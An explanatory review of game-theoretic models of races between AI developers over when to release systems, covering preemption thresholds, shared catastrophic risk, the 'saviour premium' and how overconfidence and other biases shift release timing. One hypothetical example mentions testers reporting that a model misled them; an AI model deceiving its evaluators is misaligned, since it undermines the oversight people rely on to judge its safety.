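# How biased beliefs change races between AI developers over when to release

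## The release decision and what counts as bias

A release race is a contest in which AI developers choose when to release a system. Each developer gains by being first but lowers the risk of a serious failure by testing for longer, so how much it loses by waiting depends on what the others do. In most models of this contest by economists and game theorists, the developers judge the dangers and one another correctly. Real developers, however, may think their own system is safer than it is, expect a rival to release sooner than it will, or dismiss a worrying test result.

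Suppose a laboratory has a finished model, and three more months of testing would lower the risk of a disaster. A rival may release a comparable model next month. The laboratory can release now, or it can keep testing and hope the rival does not release first.

### What enters the choice

A laboratory's release decision depends on four quantities and the date on which it expects its rival to release. V is the value of the prize for releasing first, D is the loss from a catastrophe if the released system is unsafe, p is the probability that the system is safe, and I is the cost of releasing it. The notation follows *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), a game-theoretic model of the race, except that Tan writes π for p.

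Tan assumes a shared catastrophe, a loss that falls on every developer no matter whose system causes it. A developer that holds back therefore still suffers the full damage if its rival releases first and the rival's system fails. In the simplest case, where the winner takes the whole prize, the developer that releases first has an expected payoff of pV − (1 − p)D − I. The other developer's expected payoff is −(1 − p)D, because it gets no prize and bears no release cost but faces the same risk of catastrophe.

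Testing raises p, but each additional month raises it by less. Tan writes p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research succeeds. On this curve, if three more months raise p from 0.90 to 0.98, the next three raise it only to 0.996.

As an invented example, let V be 100, D 1,000 and I 10, with p at 0.90 today and 0.98 after three months of testing. Releasing now is worth 90 − 100 − 10, or −20. Testing and still releasing first is worth 98 − 20 − 10, or 68. Testing and losing to a rival whose system has a p of 0.90 is worth −100. The better choice depends on how likely the rival is to release during those three months. If the chance is one in four, testing is worth 26 on average, so the laboratory should test. If the chance is above about 52%, it should release now, even though it expects a loss from doing so.

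The rival is making the same calculation, which is why these models look for an equilibrium: a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone, given its beliefs. Suppose both laboratories face the two options above, and a coin toss decides who counts as first if they release on the same day. If each expects the other to test, testing is worth 24 and releasing now is worth −20, so both test. If each expects the other to release now, releasing is worth −60 and testing −100, so both release. Both outcomes are equilibria, and in neither has anyone made a mistake. The laboratories simply expect different things of each other. (Let them pick any day instead of one of two, and each would like to go a day before the other, which is where the formal race models begin.)

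Game theorists usually also assume a common prior, meaning that players start from the same probabilities and differ only because they have seen different information. If one laboratory puts a system's p at 0.90 and another puts it at 0.98, then under a common prior at least one of them has seen something the other has not, and they would agree if they pooled their information. The assumption rules out laboratories that have the same information and still disagree, but it allows mistakes that they all share, such as starting from the same overly optimistic estimate.

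### Where beliefs can go wrong

A laboratory can misjudge its own p or its own chance of winning. For example, it might put an untested model at 0.98 because its engineers are good, although its earlier models stood at 0.90 at the same stage. It can also misjudge its rival, whose release date, standards and willingness to hold back are hard to see from outside. It might take a burst of hiring as proof of a launch next month. Finally, it can misjudge evidence of risk and revise p or D too much or too little when news comes in. If testers report that the model misled them, for instance, managers might blame the test without checking it.

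A laboratory can be right to think itself safer than a rival. Tan points out that if laboratories invest different amounts in safety research, their systems will differ in p, and the more careful laboratory will be correct to believe its system is safer. Some mistaken beliefs also delay release rather than hasten it. A laboratory that wrongly believes its rival is a year behind will test for longer than it otherwise would.

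### Bias, values, ignorance and incentive

A bias is a systematic gap between what a developer believes and what the evidence available to it supports. Systematic errors tend to go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over many decisions as random errors tend to. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that errors of judgment are often systematic. They added that experts make many of the same errors as laymen, citing studies of stockbrokers, electrical engineers, intelligence analysts and physicians.

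The other half of the definition sets the standard for bias, which is the available evidence rather than the truth. Psychologists often use the truth. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), for instance, defines bias in terms of representations "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". That standard is too harsh for developers, because nobody can know everything about a new system before its release.

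*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) shows that a belief can be wrong even when it is the best estimate from the available information. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten questions right on a quiz. The quiz turns out to be hard, and afterwards she has a vague feeling that she got two. Such feelings are unreliable, so her best estimate lies between two and five, perhaps three. If her true score is two, she has overestimated it, even though she used her information well. After an easy quiz, the same reasoning would lead her to underestimate her score. Similarly, a laboratory that reasons soundly from its experience with ordinary models would be too optimistic about an unusually dangerous one.

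That is ignorance, one of three things an outsider can mistake for bias. The second is a difference in values, where the laboratory sees the danger accurately but cares less about it than others would. The third is incentive. A laboratory may know that releasing is a bad gamble and release anyway, because the race makes waiting worse. Tan calls the range of prize values in which this happens the "suicide region". The table applies the invented numbers from above to each explanation.

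| What lies behind the choice | Value of releasing now | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs fit the evidence: one chance in four that the rival goes first | −20 | 26 |
| Bias about itself: it believes its p is 0.98 already | 68 | 26 |
| Bias about the rival: it sees three chances in four where the evidence supports one | −20 | −58 |
| Bias about the evidence of risk: it dismisses warnings and puts D at 100 | 70 | 62 |
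| Values: it accepts that D is 1,000 and gives the loss a tenth of its weight | 70 | 62 |
| Ignorance: the evidence supports three chances in four, but the rival has secretly postponed | −20 | −58 |
| Incentive: it knows that the rival will release next month | −20 | −100 |

Only the laboratory in the top row tests. The other six release early, and an observer cannot tell them apart by release date alone. Even seeing a laboratory's private calculations might not help. A laboratory that dismisses the warnings gets the same two figures as one that does not care about the harm, and a laboratory that misreads its rival gets the same two figures as one that never heard of the rival's delay.

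The laboratories would, however, respond differently to news about the rival. The laboratory that doesn't know its rival has postponed would not release if it found out. The one that acts on incentive would not release if the rival made a believable promise to wait. A laboratory that gives the harm little weight might release in either case, because even a small remaining chance of losing the prize can outweigh the harm it counts. Bias is harder to identify, since a biased laboratory may misread the news itself. The best sign of bias is a series of forecasts that miss in the same direction even though better evidence was available, and a single release can't show such a pattern.

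Psychologists face a similar problem in explaining why young people seem to make riskier choices than their elders. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* raises the possibility that young people are more tolerant of risk rather than overconfident. In a laboratory game, researchers can measure risk tolerance separately. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The opponent's previous move predicted unsafe choices, but a participant's measured appetite for risk did not. This favours the race over personal values as an explanation. However, the result about the opponent came from an exploratory analysis, and each participant bore the risk of a setback alone, so the game did not include a shared catastrophe.

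### The psychological findings

Four findings recur in arguments about biased developers. The broadest is overconfidence, which means overrating one's own safety, skill or chance of winning, or the precision of one's estimates. Moore and Healy describe an early study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked them to state how likely they were to be right. Participants' confidence regularly exceeded their accuracy.

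Moore and Healy split overconfidence into three kinds. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is. In a release race, a developer would be overestimating if it set its own p too high. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others, as when a developer sets its p above its rival's without grounds. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, such as the rival's release date. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

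The different kinds of overconfidence do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. If making an advanced AI system safe counts as a hard task, quiz results suggest that laboratories would overestimate their own safety while ranking themselves below their rivals. This differs from the popular picture of a laboratory convinced that only it can be trusted. Evidence of overestimation therefore can't support an argument that depends on overplacement, which is overrating oneself relative to others.

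The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers keep doing this despite long experience of missed deadlines. They argued that planners focus on the parts of the project in front of them and neglect the record of similar projects. Each possible delay is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. A laboratory that allows three months for testing may therefore well need longer. The fallacy can also cause a laboratory to rush its own release, if a rival announces an over-optimistic launch date and the laboratory believes it.

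Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In the classic 1960 experiment, summarised by Roy-Stang and Davies, Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind the series by proposing as many other series as they liked. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21% stated it correctly. Many of the others settled on a narrower rule, such as numbers rising by two, without looking hard enough for a series that would disprove it. The equivalent in AI development would be a team that believes its model is safe and keeps running the tests it expects the model to pass.

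Motivated reasoning differs from confirmation bias in that it starts from a wish rather than a belief. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want a particular conclusion rely on the ways of thinking most likely to produce it, but can't believe whatever they please because they still need justifications that seem reasonable. Such justifications are probably easy to find for new AI systems, because test results can often be interpreted in more than one way.

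Motivated reasoning also makes bias harder to distinguish from incentive. A larger prize V gives a laboratory both a sound reason to release early and a reason to want to believe that p is high. A finding that laboratories cut testing when the prize rises would therefore not show whether incentive or bias was responsible. The planning fallacy is easier to distinguish from incentive, because Kahneman and Tversky reported that it frequently occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating.

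It is uncertain how much of this applies to the people who make decisions about AI. Roy-Stang and Davies argue that developers, safety researchers and policymakers may all be prone to such biases, and to others such as the ostrich effect, which is the avoidance of unwelcome information. But their paper is a literature review. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI safety and reasoned about how each might apply, without measuring any developer's beliefs. Some of their examples also involve too much caution, such as when people mistake a few rare failures for a general pattern and impose needless precautions.

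The bias they link most directly to racing is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's control over a situation. They cite evidence that stress and competition make it worse, and infer that developers racing to release before a competitor may suffer from it more. The study they cite also tied the illusion to poor results in financial trading, which is very different from testing an AI model. To check whether people overestimate their control over AI systems, they propose an online game in which an AI partner follows a player's instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Players then rate how much control they had.

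## Race models with unbiased developers

A developer can release too early without making any of these mistakes. In several models, developers know the risks, predict one another correctly and still release systems that all of them would have preferred to test for longer. Their release time is the benchmark for judging bias, which can explain only how much earlier or later biased developers release.

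### Skill, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

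The size of μ determines how much skipping precautions helps a team. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while capabilities can differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.5, that one point outweighs any possible lead in capability.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

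Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins 1/n of the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team also adds ε of risk to the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. With more teams, s is lower because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

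When every team can see every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but how safely it can win depends on the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. The runner-up's expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

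Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take risks, while strong ones are careful. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
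| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does information about where the teams stand. A team without it has to guess whether cutting corners would change the result, and usually it would not. But when two teams know they are nearly level, each can see that cutting corners slightly would decide the race.

As an exception to the rule about the number of teams, extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

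The result suggests that giving developers a more accurate picture of their rivals could make the race less safe, although the teams in the model are ignorant rather than biased. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Laboratories that publish benchmark scores with each new model know much more.

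### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan, who revised his model in May 2026, asks how large the prize V must be, at a given p, before a developer would rather release than let its rival go first.

The payoff for going first, pV − (1 − p)D − I, exceeds the payoff for coming second, −(1 − p)D, by pV − I. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, cancels because the developer bears it in either case. The developer therefore prefers to go first whenever V is above I/p, the preemption threshold. As long as the developer thinks both systems have the same p, this threshold is the same whether the catastrophe would be a small accident or the end of civilisation.

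Separately, the release is worth its own risk only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is above zero. This means V must exceed (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which Tan calls the survival threshold.

Suppose I = 20, p = 0.7 and D = 100. The preemption threshold is 20/0.7, or 28.6, and the survival threshold is 50/0.7, or 71.4. If the prize is worth 50, a developer expects to lose 15 if it releases and 30 if it lets its rival release, so it releases, and this is not an error. If D rises to 1,000, the survival threshold rises to 457 and the preemption threshold stays at 28.6.

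Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back keeps the peace and avoids the catastrophe. The threshold for striking first is then (I + (1 − p)D)/p, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Deterrence normally works this way, but it fails in his race because holding back does not avert the harm.

Even the survival threshold is too low for the two developers together, because each counts only its own loss. To maximize their combined payoff, a developer would have to count D twice and wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p, which is 114.3 in the example. If the prize is worth 90, a developer can therefore expect a clear profit from a release that lowers their combined expected payoff.

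Longer testing narrows the gap between the two thresholds. With p at 0.95 instead of 0.7, they are 21.1 and 26.3, and few prizes would lead an accurate developer to knowingly take a losing gamble.

Both thresholds rise if the second developer receives a share S of the prize. The preemption threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)p) and the survival threshold becomes (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). With S at 0.2, they are 47.6 and 89.3. If the two developers split the prize equally, going first brings only the cost of releasing and no advantage, so the motive for preemption disappears.

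Two of the propositions that Tan builds on these formulas appear to contain slips. Proposition 2 gives the condition under which the preemption threshold lies below the survival threshold, but the printed condition, D > (pV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − p), includes V, which appears in neither threshold. Setting the first below the second gives

I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + (1 − p)D),

which simplifies to D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)) for any S below one half. With no prize for second place, any D above zero is enough. With S at 0.2 and the other numbers as before, D must exceed 22.2.

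In Proposition 3, Tan says that the range between the thresholds widens as D grows. He subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold, but that difference falls as D rises. With the subtraction reversed, the range widens by (1 − p)/((1 − S)p) for each unit of D, or about 0.43 in the example without a second prize. Doubling D from 100 to 200 doubles the width from 42.9 to 85.7. His conclusions hold after both corrections.

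### Would the rival really release?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other releases. Suppose instead that the rival releases with probability q, and that otherwise nobody releases and both get zero. The expected loss from waiting is then q(1 − p)D, and releasing is better only if V is above (I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D)/p.

This gives a threshold of 28.6 again if the rival is certain to release, 32.9 if the chance of release is nine in ten, 50 if it is one half, and 71.4 if the rival is certain to wait. So D drops out only when q is exactly 1. For a very large catastrophe, with D at 10,000, a one-in-ten chance that the rival would wait raises the threshold from 28.6 to 457. An accurate developer facing extinction therefore has a strong reason to find out whether its rival would wait.

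An argument for putting q close to 1 comes from the older economics of preemption on which Tan builds. Suppose the prize grows over time while p stays at 0.7. Once V reaches 71.4, releasing breaks even, so each developer expects the other to release then. But a developer that releases slightly earlier, at 70, expects to lose only 1, compared with 30 if its rival releases first. If both see this, each wants to release at 69, and so on down to 28.6, where going first is no better than coming second. Neither holds back, because both know that restraint would end eventually. The argument is weaker if p is rising quickly, since a later release by the rival is then less dangerous, and it fails if something can stop the rival from releasing later.

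Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

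Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. If the other country keeps to the baseline, doing the same is worth 60 and accelerating is worth 80 − c, so accelerating is better only if c is below 20, or in general below (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the other country accelerates, keeping to the baseline is worth 40 − c and accelerating is worth 60 − c. In this case c cancels, as D does for Tan, and accelerating is always better.

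At c = 10 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. At c = 50 there are two equilibria. In one, both hold back and get 60 each, and a country that accelerated alone would get only 30. In the other, both accelerate and get 10 each, and a country that held back alone would get −10. A large enough risk therefore gives each country a reason to keep holding back if the other does, but not to start holding back while the other accelerates.

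The two papers agree about what happens when the rival races, but they disagree about whether to assume that it will. Tan says that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in his the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. Yet his payoffs also allow restraint if each developer chooses only once. With a prize of 50, two developers who both wait get zero, and one that released instead would expect to lose 15. The prospect of a later release rules out this restraint, so a promise to wait would work only if it removed that prospect.

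Another difference makes restraint look better in the RAND model. At the baseline pace, AGI still arrives, one of the countries still wins the prize, and neither incurs c, so as a pair they lose nothing by choosing safety. In Tan's model, a developer that waits has to give up or postpone the prize, which seems closer to the position of a laboratory with a finished system.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. A country that accelerates can then expect the other to accelerate from then on, so restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is likely to take many rounds to arrive and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of retaliation works only if countries can detect acceleration, which is why the RAND researchers emphasize verification. They also assume that both countries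 assess the risks and rewards identically, and leave differing perceptions to future work.

### Waiting too long

Competition can also delay releases. A developer that waits may learn from its rival's accidents, and if both hope to learn this way, neither releases first.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms that can each release an AI system now or spend one period testing it. A safe system earns a profit each period. If a system is unsafe, its maker pays for liability and then withdraws it. When both firms are in the market, they share it equally, unless one entered first with a safe system, in which case that firm keeps more than half.

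Suppose the profit and the liability are both 1 and the two periods count equally. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and testing would reveal for certain whether it is. A firm that releases at once then loses 0.10 on average and learns nothing it could not learn from the test, so if the firms coordinated, both would wait.

But a first mover that keeps 80% of the market has an advantage later if both systems prove safe. If the systems fail independently, that happens about 20% of the time, and the advantage is worth about 0.06. This is too little to make a firm release early alone, but if its rival also releases early, the two share the early loss, each bears only 0.05, and releasing is worthwhile. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to "fear of missing out". If the systems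 are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, the advantage is worth 0.135, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. On this account, laboratories that build on similar methods would race harder, even without misjudging anything.

The opposite failure appears when tests are less reliable. Suppose two firms have identical systems with a 60% chance of being unsafe, a test catches 75% of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. If both firms released at once, they would expect a joint profit of 0.20, because they would learn early whether the systems were safe and could withdraw them if not. If both wait, they expect a joint profit of about 0.14. But a firm that releases first alone expects only 0.04, compared with 0.07 if both wait, so neither releases first, though each would like the other to.

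In this model each firm pays only for the harm its own system does, and it can end that harm by withdrawing the system. Waiting therefore protects a firm, as it does in the nuclear standoff. These assumptions fit a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice better than a shared catastrophe. "Too long" is also judged by the firms' joint profit. When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that society is generally better off if both firms wait, unless the later period counts for much more than the first.

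In the same paper, even a monopolist releases too readily if the share of the harm it is liable for is too small relative to the share of the benefits it keeps as profit. Some of the early releases that people blame on the race may therefore come from weak liability.

*To Regulate or Not* (2019), by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, presents another model in which developers can be too cautious. Developers advance step by step and can go faster by skipping precautions, at the risk of a setback. When a decisive lead is close, those who skip precautions tend to win, which leaves society worse off. In longer races, society would benefit under some conditions if developers took more risks.

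### How much time competition removes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI laboratories. He looked at the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research that makes models more capable. They use 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three.

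| Who sets the pace | Share for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory, in a race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory, if arriving early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the research share that would maximise the laboratories' combined expected value, so it excludes the effects of a catastrophe or a delay on everyone else.

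A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Under the common rule, the month has to cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25% to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a cut of about 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two laboratories bear the rest, and this alone would triple the requirement to 0.75%. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5, so each month of delay worsens those odds.

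The share of the extra risk that the contest explains depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces, because they multiply each other. If he removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to its level under the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all of the danger it creates, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the total fall. The average of the two shares is 65%.

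The 18 months and the 75% in this scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half of their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they chose to do so. The 69 months are a result of the model, but the 18 months are an input, and the contest looks powerful partly because it had to be strong enough to account for the assumed speed.

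The result also weakens as the assumed probability of catastrophe falls. When Gan starts from 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if he removes it first, 20% if he removes it second, and 44% on average. Below about 11.8%, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour, because laboratories would want to go faster than assumed even without one. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the probability during full-speed development should be higher than these general estimates.

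Timing causes a similar problem, because the calibration fails if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, and Gan cites forecasts for this period with medians between 9 and 18 months. If he keeps the contest at its original strength in the shorter periods, the laboratories race at the highest research share allowed, and removing the contest first still closes about 91% of the gap. The direction of the result therefore holds, but the comparison of 18 months with 69 does not.

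The long delay depends on two further assumptions. First, computing power doubles every six months, so by month 69 the laboratories have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start and can finish with such a tiny research share. Second, safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate during the delay. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

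The probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. Gan reports a related finding: *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, by contrast, each new laboratory brings its own computing power. If it also brings its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one laboratory to five.

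Publishing all capability findings immediately would have the same effect as the common rule, since no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own work. Armstrong and colleagues found openness dangerous, but the teams in their model learn only how capable the others are, and a team that knows its rival is close still wants to beat it. Gan's laboratories share the discoveries themselves, so none gains by being faster. He accepts that real publication is late and incomplete, so part of the race would remain.

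If just one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories.

Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. Because the accord leaves each laboratory free to set its own pace, it does not slow the race in his model. Audits might still lead to more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which would undo part of the benefit. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability would be about 4%.

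He does not model how well the audits would work. The laboratories in his model already know exactly how dangerous their systems are, so they would learn nothing new from an audit. For a laboratory that has misjudged its own safety, learning of the mistake might be the most useful result of an audit.

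## Models in which developers overrate themselves

A laboratory that overrates the safety of its own system has more reason to release early, but how much more depends mostly on how safe it thinks its rival's system is. Its preemption threshold barely moves if it is equally optimistic about both systems, but can fall to zero if it is optimistic only about its own. A laboratory may also overrate its speed or skill, which can even slow a race down.

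### The saviour premium

In Tan's basic model, both systems are equally likely to be safe, so the expected loss from a catastrophe cancels. Tan then lets a developer believe that the two systems differ. Call its estimate for its own system p_self and its estimate for the rival's p_rival. Going first is worth p_self·V − (1 − p_self)D − I, and letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − p_rival)D. The first exceeds the second by

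p_self·V − I + D(p_self − p_rival).

The last term is the saviour premium, the extra incentive to release first that a developer gets from believing its own system is safer than the rival's. The developer thinks releasing first lowers the probability of a catastrophe by p_self − p_rival, and the premium is that reduction multiplied by the size of the loss, D. Setting the whole expression to zero gives a new preemption threshold, (I − D(p_self − p_rival))/p_self.

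In the earlier example, I is 20, D is 100 and the true p is 0.7 for both systems, so the accurate threshold is 28.6. If both developers believe that every system has a p of 0.8, there is no premium, and the threshold falls to 20/0.8, or 25. If each believes that p is 0.8 for its own system and 0.7 for its rival's, the premium is 10, and the threshold falls to (20 − 10)/0.8, or 12.5. Each developer makes the same mistake about its own system in both cases. If the prize doubled every year, it would reach the threshold about two months sooner under shared optimism and about fourteen months sooner under relative optimism.

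A larger catastrophe makes this worse. With D at 200, the premium is 20, which covers the whole cost of releasing, so the threshold is zero and the developer would rather go first even if the prize is worth nothing. With D at 1,000, it would accept a further loss of 80 to go first. Warnings about catastrophe might therefore speed up a laboratory that thinks it is safer than its rivals, because the more it fears a disaster, the less it wants to leave the release to someone else. Tan concludes that the developers most worried about catastrophe and about their rivals' standards have the strongest incentive to race. He links this to the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor that most overestimates the benefit of acting tends to be the one that acts.

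The premium requires overplacement, and the quiz results on hard tasks give some reason to doubt that developers have it. A developer that overrates itself but ranks its rival higher might put its own p at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.85. Its threshold would then be 31.3, higher than the accurate one, or 87.5 with D at 1,000. So a developer can be too optimistic about its own system and still be more willing than an accurate developer to let its rival go first.

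All these thresholds assume that the rival will certainly release if the developer waits. If the rival releases only with probability q, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − p_self)D − q(1 − p_rival)D)/p_self.

| Chance that the rival releases | Accurate: 0.7 for both | Shared optimism: 0.8 for both | Relative optimism: 0.8 for itself, 0.7 for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 28.6 | 25 | 12.5 |
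| One half | 50 | 37.5 | 31.3 |
| None | 71.4 | 50 | 50 |

Shared optimism matters much more when the rival might hold back. In the bottom row, the developer compares its own release with no release, so its view of the rival's system makes no difference. An industry too optimistic about everyone's safety would therefore behave almost normally in an all-out race but would be much too quick to break a pause.

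Tan's paradox about fear also depends on q. A larger D lowers the threshold only if q is greater than (1 − p_self)/(1 − p_rival), the ratio of the two risks as the developer sees them. In the example that ratio is 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. Even a developer with a high opinion of itself therefore becomes more cautious as D rises if it gives its rival an even chance of waiting. Its threshold is 31.3 when D is 100 and 37.5 when D is 200.

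### When one developer really is safer

A developer may be right about its own superiority, for instance because it has invested more in safety research. Suppose laboratory A's system has a p of 0.8, laboratory B's has a p of 0.7, and both know it. A's threshold is 12.5, as before, but its belief is now correct. B's premium is negative, which raises its threshold to (20 + 10)/0.7, or 42.9. If the prize is between 12.5 and 42.9, A wants to go first and B prefers to go second, so the safer system comes out first.

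Two equal developers release as soon as a growing prize reaches 28.6, because each fears being beaten. A also has time to wait, since it knows that B won't release before the prize reaches 42.9, and it can hold off until the prize is almost that large. The justified premium is a reason for A to release before B, but not to release immediately. A and B's combined payoff from A's release is negative until the prize reaches 75.

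A problem arises when B also believes that it is the safer laboratory. If both laboratories have accurate beliefs, A's premium is D times 0.1 and B's is D times −0.1, so the two sum to zero. If both premiums are positive, at least one laboratory is wrong, and an outsider can tell this without knowing how safe either system is.

The disagreement can begin without bias. Each laboratory has watched its own safety work closely and seen little of its rival's, so each might reasonably start out thinking itself safer. But if they shared a common prior, they would stop disagreeing once they honestly compared their estimates.

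A laboratory benefits from looking safe whatever it believes, so its public claims are weak evidence that it thinks itself safer. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as people who justify racing by their own superior safety, but as he reports their arguments, only Elon Musk's clearly fits that description. Musk presented xAI as a correction to competitors whose systems he considered misaligned, which is a claim about p. Dario Amodei argued that being at the frontier gives Anthropic leverage over the whole industry's safety standards, which would raise p_rival and shrink the premium if it worked. Sam Altman's argument that an American-led system is a hedge against authoritarian ones is largely about who should hold the prize.

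When two overconfident laboratories release also depends on whether each knows what the other believes. If A and B both think themselves safer and both know that they disagree, each expects the other to be willing to release first at any prize above 12.5, and both release at about that point. But if each assumes that its rival accepts being the less safe of the two, each expects the rival to wait until the prize reaches 42.9 and plans to release just before then. The two overconfident laboratories would then release later than two accurate ones, which release at a prize of 28.6.

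Economists who study overconfident competitors usually assume that these competitors know they disagree. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, defend this assumption with research on the "blind spot bias", the tendency to notice other people's biases but not one's own. They cite a survey in which experienced financial managers thought that other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not recognise their own overconfidence. They also cite contrary evidence from a laboratory experiment by Ludwig and Nafziger, in which most participants believed that others were unbiased. The evidence therefore doesn't settle which of the two release points is more likely.

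### When overconfidence slows a race

In the models so far, developers overrate the safety of their systems. They might instead overrate their ability to win the race. Economists often study this kind of overconfidence with a Tullock contest, in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. For AI developers, effort would mean the money, staff and computing power they put into speed.

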